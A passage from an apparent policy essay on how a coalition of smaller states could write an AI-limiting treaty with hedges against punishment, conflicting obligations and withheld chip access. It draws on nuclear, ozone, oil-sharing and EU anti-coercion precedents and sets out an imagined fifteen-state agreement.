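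But the chance is that low only while the partner does nothing the supplier strongly dislikes. If the partner joined a treaty that Washington opposed and q rose to 0.3, its expected loss would be 3.84, far more than the benefit of J = 1 used earlier. Close dependence makes sense for a government that does not expect to disagree with its supplier about anything important. A government that might want to limit AI would give up that option in advance by depending so closely on its supplier, even if nobody asked it to.

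The terms can also change without any disagreement. After April 2027, G42 and Core42 will have to go through a separate approval process unless they have become American companies, and the July rule does not explain what becoming American would involve. Saudi Arabia made similar investments but received a licence that officials can revoke. June Park, a political economist, told EnterpriseAM that American defence ties and an American export officer in the Emirates may explain the difference. Democratic lawmakers have asked whether an Abu Dhabi investor's purchase of 49% of the Trump family's cryptocurrency company influenced the chip approvals. If the favourable terms depend partly on ties to one president, they may not last after he leaves office.

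## Hedges a coalition can build into its terms

A state that prepares alone has to fund every hedge itself. Governments that write a treaty together can make joining less damaging for all of them, often with little expense beyond the negotiations. Most treaty terms help much more with some of the three kinds of loss than with others.

| Term | Punishment | Conflict of obligations | Withheld reward |
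|---|---|---|---|
| Entry into force after a set number of ratifications | Fewer states exposed alone | No help | No help |
| Joint signing by a region | Neighbours exposed together | No help | Rivals for the same offer sign too |
| Phased duties | Little help | Time to rearrange contracts | No help |
| Observer status | Less to punish | No duties yet | Less reason to exclude |
| Right to deal with non-members | Removes a pretext | Can remove most of it | No help |
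| Shared compute | Replaces part of the loss | No help | A partial substitute |
| Joint response | Makes punishing costlier | No help | Hard to prove |

### Joining at the same time

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) bound no state until 90 days after the fiftieth ratification. Such a threshold means no government takes on the duties alone, and in the earlier model the chance of punishment may fall as the group grows. But a leading state can act before the treaty takes effect, as the American defence secretary did when he wrote to Sweden before it had signed anything.

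A demanding threshold also makes a treaty easier to block. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named states, and thirty years later it is still not in force because several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals had a more practical rule, requiring ratification by at least 11 states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption.

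The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which established Latin America's nuclear-weapon-free zone, let each state choose whether to wait for others before being bound. By default, a state that ratified was bound only when the whole region had joined and the outside nuclear powers had signed protocols, but it could waive those conditions, and most states did. Brazil ratified in 1968 without a waiver and was not bound until 1994, and in the meantime its armed forces ran a secret nuclear programme. Conditional ratification lets states show support early with little commitment, sometimes so little that the support means nothing.

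The best precedent for joint signing is the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. Its Article 4 allows a group of states to meet their targets jointly, and the EU and its then fifteen members ratified together in May 2002, a year after the United States had rejected the treaty. About half of the Dutch respondents in a 2020 survey would have accepted joining the nuclear ban alongside European allies. Joint signing also makes a withheld reward less painful, because the neighbours that might have collected it are in the coalition too. However, the group can ratify together only once its slowest parliament has approved, and members can also leave together. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states jointly recommended leaving the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, and Finland followed within weeks.

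### Phased duties and observers

Phasing in duties helps most when a state's existing obligations conflict with the coalition's terms. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons lets a state that hosts another country's nuclear weapons join first and remove them by a deadline. Its members later set that deadline at 90 days, which is very little time to renegotiate a role in NATO. The Mine Ban Treaty gives members four years to destroy their stockpiles and ten to clear their minefields. The Montreal Protocol let developing countries that used little of the ozone-depleting chemicals delay their cuts by ten years.

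Ten years to comply would be far too long for AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year. If a coalition set a ceiling on training computation and let a member ignore it for three years, a run at the ceiling would by then produce a model that would have needed 27 times as much computation when the ceiling was set. The paper's draft agreement gives members 120 days to find their AI chips and put every cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared facilities. A rich state with a few large data centres might meet that deadline, but a state that has to draft a law first probably would not.

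Observer status lets a government take part without accepting duties. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) requires its members to invite non-members to their meetings, and several American allies, including Germany, attended the first two. Germany skipped the third, in 2025. A leading state has less reason to punish an observer than a member, but an observer contributes nothing to the limits and may never join.

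States can also do the reverse and follow the rules without signing. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by its principles, and admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A similar arrangement would suit a government whose supplier objects more to its joining a coalition than to its following the coalition's rules. Taiwan's case is different, though, because the United States wanted the inspections.

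### Permission to keep dealing with outsiders

A coalition can remove much of the conflict of obligations by stating what members may still do with non-members. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions did this because many of the negotiating states had troops serving beside American forces, which might use the weapons. Article 21 allows members to engage in "military cooperation and operations with States not party to this Convention", even if those states do things the convention forbids its members to do. A member still may not produce, stockpile or use cluster munitions itself, or expressly request their use when the choice of munitions is entirely its own.

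Most NATO members, including Britain, France and Germany, belong to the cluster convention, and none belongs to the TPNW, which has no such article. Cluster munitions matter much less to the alliance than nuclear weapons do, so the article cannot explain the whole difference, but it probably explains some of it. The article also has a drawback. German broadcasters reported in 2024 that the United States had sent cluster shells to Ukraine from a depot in Germany, although Germany had destroyed its own.

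Leading states can exploit a loosely worded exception in a treaty. Article 98 of the International Criminal Court's statute says that the court may not ask a member to break certain agreements with other countries. Many governments understood this to mean existing agreements, mainly on troops stationed abroad. From 2002, the United States cited Article 98 as the legal basis for new immunity agreements that it pressed court members to sign. An AI treaty should therefore list the dealings it protects, such as buying chips, renting cloud services and sharing intelligence, and specify whether it also covers agreements made after signing.

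### Lending compute to a member that loses access

In 1973 Arab oil producers embargoed the United States and the Netherlands. The next year, oil-importing countries founded the International Energy Agency under an agreement that required members to hold reserves and to share oil if one member's supply fell by more than 7%. Because a measured shortage triggers the sharing, nobody has to prove why the supply fell.

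Basing help on the size of a loss, whatever its cause, would suit AI well, because a secretariat could release help once it confirmed that a country had lost, say, a fifth of its rented compute within a month. Other members would then lend machine time from centres they control.

The oil-sharing precedent is weaker in practice than on paper. Sweden requested an allocation under the sharing rules in 1979 and did not get one, and members have preferred to release reserves together onto the world market. Sharing compute has a further problem, because nearly all the lenders' chips are American designs. Washington could warn a lender that its next chip shipment depended on ending the loan, and the lender would then have to decide whether keeping its neighbour's tax office running was worth the risk to its own supply.

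### Responding together

The best-developed model for a joint response is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675*, known as the Anti-Coercion Instrument. The European Commission proposed it in December 2021, when China was blocking Lithuanian goods after Taiwan opened an office in Vilnius under its own name. The regulation defines economic coercion as a foreign measure, applied or threatened, that affects trade or investment and aims to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular act. Failing to act can count as a measure, so never issuing a licence could qualify. The act being targeted can be as slight as expressing a position, and the preamble mentions foreign policy actions, so joining a treaty would count.

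The procedure has five steps:

1. The Commission examines the measure, normally for no more than four months. Companies can submit evidence in confidence.
2. If it finds coercion, it asks the Council, where national governments vote, to confirm the finding. The Council decides by qualified majority, normally within ten weeks.
3. The Commission tells the foreign government to stop and offers talks, which may include mediation or international adjudication. The time allowed before it judges whether they have failed is normally no more than six months.
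4. If they fail, the Commission selects countermeasures in proportion to the injury. IEU Monitoring (2023) lists import duties, export licences, and restrictions on services, investment and public contracts.
5. The countermeasures take effect within three months, so that the other side has a last chance to withdraw.

If every step of the EU's process took the full time allowed, a member state would wait about fifteen months, and officials could take longer if they gave reasons. By comparison, the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models lasted 18 days. The EU can move much faster than these limits require, and in urgent cases it can skip the final warning. It can also adopt countermeasures while the other government has only made a threat, and have them take effect on the day that government carries it out.

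The regulation also requires the Commission to weigh whether the foreign government has a legitimate and internationally recognised concern. Washington would say, sometimes truthfully, that it was worried about chips reaching China. A halt to intelligence sharing would fall outside the regulation because it doesn't affect trade or investment.

The EU appears never to have used its Anti-Coercion Instrument. In January 2025, CEPA called it an untested law and suggested that the EU might use it against the Diffusion Rule's chip caps. Houthoff's *The EU’s Anti-Coercion Instrument* still refers to its "potential deployment". The EU came closest to using it in January 2026, when President Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his plans for Greenland. President Macron called for the EU to use the instrument, and Trump dropped the threat within days. Share prices had also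 fallen and NATO's secretary-general had stepped in, so the instrument may have had little to do with Trump's decision.

Europe has exports it could withhold. Jacques Delors Institute's *Relearning the Language of Power* (2026) counts 67 products for which the United States gets more than 80% of its imports from the EU, and 41 for which China does. One of the products is insulin, which any European government would find hard to withhold from patients, so specialised machinery is a more plausible choice. The institute also finds that Europe could deter China more strongly if it coordinated export controls with Japan. Under the regulation, the Commission is to consult or cooperate with other countries under similar pressure.

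A treaty could go further and require members to respond, but the value of that duty would depend on its wording. NATO's Article 5 commits each ally to take "such action as it deems necessary", so an ally could comply while doing very little. A fixed minimum, such as a joint suspension of one agreed category of exports within 30 days, would be more credible, but fewer states would sign it.

### What published drafts say about outside pressure

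Most published proposals for limiting advanced AI assume that members will be the ones applying pressure. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrows from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which restrict what members may supply to others. Miotti, writing in *Persuasion*, proposes that members respond to an outside developer with export controls, sanctions or cooperation between their intelligence services. *The Closing Window* (2026) assumes that the United States and China would each bring in their allies, and raises the concern that as AI development spreads, an agreement will have to satisfy more governments.

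Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, have published the fullest draft of such terms. The United States and China lead the coalition from the start. Members could not run training above 10^24 operations and would need approval above 10^22. Chip transfers would be presumptively approved between members and presumptively denied to non-members. According to the draft's commentary, members could also stop non-members from renting chips or using hosted models. Members could respond to a state that builds superintelligence with "Protective Actions", from sabotage by hacking to military strikes as a last resort.

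Under this agreement, a smaller state would lose access by staying out rather than by joining, but joining would expose it in other ways. A technical body must approve every transfer of AI chips, and the United States and China can each veto its decisions, so either could lawfully hold up a small member's order. The two can also amend the agreement without the other members' consent. A member that objects can leave with a year's notice, but it must first give up or disable its larger chip clusters and its chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues want leaving to be hard because they think a single country that builds superintelligence could kill everyone. A government that shares their fear may accept these terms, but the terms contain almost no hedge against the United States and China.

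*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (Amadori et al., 2025) assumes that neither superpower will join at first. It argues that without an agreement, middle powers may have to ally with one superpower and hope that it respects their sovereignty after winning the race to superintelligence, a strategy it calls the "Vassal's Wager". Two of its proposed terms address outside pressure. The agreement would take effect only when its signatories had at least 20% of world economic output and 20% of world population, so that no state suffered heavy losses while the group was weak. Members would then impose penalties together at thresholds fixed in advance, which would spread any retaliation across all of them.

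The EU and India together would just about meet both conditions at market exchange rates. The population condition is hard to meet without India, because a fifth of humanity is about 1.6 billion people and the EU has about 450 million. India's government would therefore have something close to a veto, and leading states would know to court it.

Amadori and co-authors want members to restrict imports of AI services from non-members. Members that did this to American services would impose on themselves the cutoff that Washington might threaten. This would weaken American threats, since Washington can't withdraw what members have already given up, but it would make a possible loss certain. Amadori and co-authors reply that the stakes include human extinction, and they warn that the coalition has to form early, because a superpower that believes it is close to superintelligence might accept even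 complete economic isolation.

### The route through trade agreements

Governments could put limits on AI into trade agreements instead of a separate treaty. Lowy Institute's *The quiet regionalisation of AI governance* argues that superpower rivalry has stalled global rules, while regional blocs such as the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) are moving fast enough to make lasting ones. Members of a trade agreement would lose market access by leaving, and a leading state would find it awkward to punish a country for signing a chapter on digital commerce.

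So far the agreements' terms are mild. Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement in 2020, promising only to try to promote ethical frameworks for AI. ASEAN's Digital Economy Framework Agreement is meant to set common rules for digital trade and data flows, and its members aimed to sign it in November 2026, according to The Star's *Singapore to push wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (2026). OECD's *Transitioning ASEAN towards the AI era* values the agreement for removing barriers to adopting AI, which is close to the opposite of limiting it. ASEAN also tends to work by consensus and through voluntary guidelines, as Lowy Institute's *Which way ASEAN’s AI governance approach* describes, so one reluctant member can block a binding limit.

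Trade agreements look more promising as protection against a cutoff. Asia Society's *ASEAN Hedges with Pax Silica* suggests that if more ASEAN members joined the American framework, they could bargain as a bloc for advance notice before Washington restricts their access to frontier models. The digital agreement would give them common standards to negotiate from. Even 60 days' notice would let a ministry test its substitute model. Global Shield Australia's *Southeast Asia FTA modernisation submission* proposes that Australia use its trade agreements in the region both to build resilience to supply shocks and to govern AI. *From Connectivity to Compliance*, from the Brussels institute EIAS, suggests that the EU could start with its bilateral deals, such as those with Singapore and Vietnam, and widen them gradually.

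Leading states can also set conditions through their own trade agreements. In its October 2025 agreement with the United States, Malaysia promised to consult Washington before entering a digital trade agreement that endangers essential American interests. A limit on AI in an ASEAN agreement might well trigger that promise, so putting the limit there protects Malaysia less than it seems to.

### An imagined agreement of fifteen states

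Suppose that seven EU members, including the Netherlands and Finland, agree with Norway, Brazil, Chile, Kenya, New Zealand, Malaysia, Singapore and the Philippines to ban training runs above 10^25 operations, roughly what 2,600 H100s could do in three months at half their top speed. If the treaty takes effect after ten ratifications, an opponent would have to keep six of the fifteen states from ratifying to block it. A threshold of seven would raise that number to nine, but seven was the smallest group that tended to grow in the earlier model, which used invented numbers.

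Some members are more exposed to American pressure than others. Under the US Commerce Department's rule of November 2026, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Malaysia or Singapore unless the recipient belongs to an American company, so officials could punish these three by delaying licences. The seven members in the EU could ask for countermeasures under the Anti-Coercion Instrument, but a qualified majority takes 15 governments that represent 65% of the EU's population, so at least eight governments would have to risk American retaliation over a treaty they had chosen not to join. The eight members outside the EU would have only the protections in the treaty.

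Members could also pledge to lend a tenth of their reserves to any member that loses access. If each of the fifteen holds the reserve of 1,000 chips costed earlier, one member cut off alone would receive 1,400 chips, more than its own reserve. Three members cut off together would get 400 each, and if a leading state cut off all fifteen, no member would be left to lend. The pledge therefore protects against a leading state that cuts off one small member as a warning to the others. It would do little for Brazil, whose 200 million people would need about twenty such reserves.

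Several governments would ask for exemptions during the negotiations. Malaysia, for example, earns rent from foreign data centres and might want them left out. A single exempt site with 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^25 operations in under three days, or one about 160 times as large in a year. Foreign developers would then have a strong reason to train there. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) warns that a country outside an agreement might set itself up as an unregulated "compute haven", and this exemption would create such a haven inside the agreement.

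The Netherlands would want its banks and hospitals to keep using American models trained far above the treaty's training ceiling, and few governments would sign without permission for such use. But a coalition that allowed it would not slow the frontier, since its members would keep paying for models they had forbidden themselves to make. The treaty would still keep the largest training runs off their territory and set a standard that others could adopt. The permission must cover only finished models, however. If it also covered training to order, a Brazilian oil company could pay an American developer to exceed the ceiling on its behalf. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans members from expressly requesting the use of those weapons, is a good model for a clause against this.

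Norway might ask for the right to operate AI-equipped weapons jointly with its NATO allies. This right would barely weaken a cap on AI training, but in a treaty against autonomous weapons it could exempt most of the weapons Norway is likely to use.

Exemptions can also defeat their own purpose. With the model's invented numbers, the chance of punishment in a group of ten is about 0.14. If V = 8 and s = 0.4, a member expects to lose 0.65, less than the benefit of J = 1, so it joins. Malaysia, whose conflict of obligations adds another 0.5, expects to lose 1.15 and stays out. Shared compute that raised s to 0.55 would cut its loss to 0.99, just enough for it to join. Exempting the data centres would cut Malaysia's loss further, to 0.65. But if the exemption lets so much training continue that the treaty is worth only half as much, J falls to 0.5 for everybody. Malaysia then still stays out,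 and so do the members that would have joined without the exemption.
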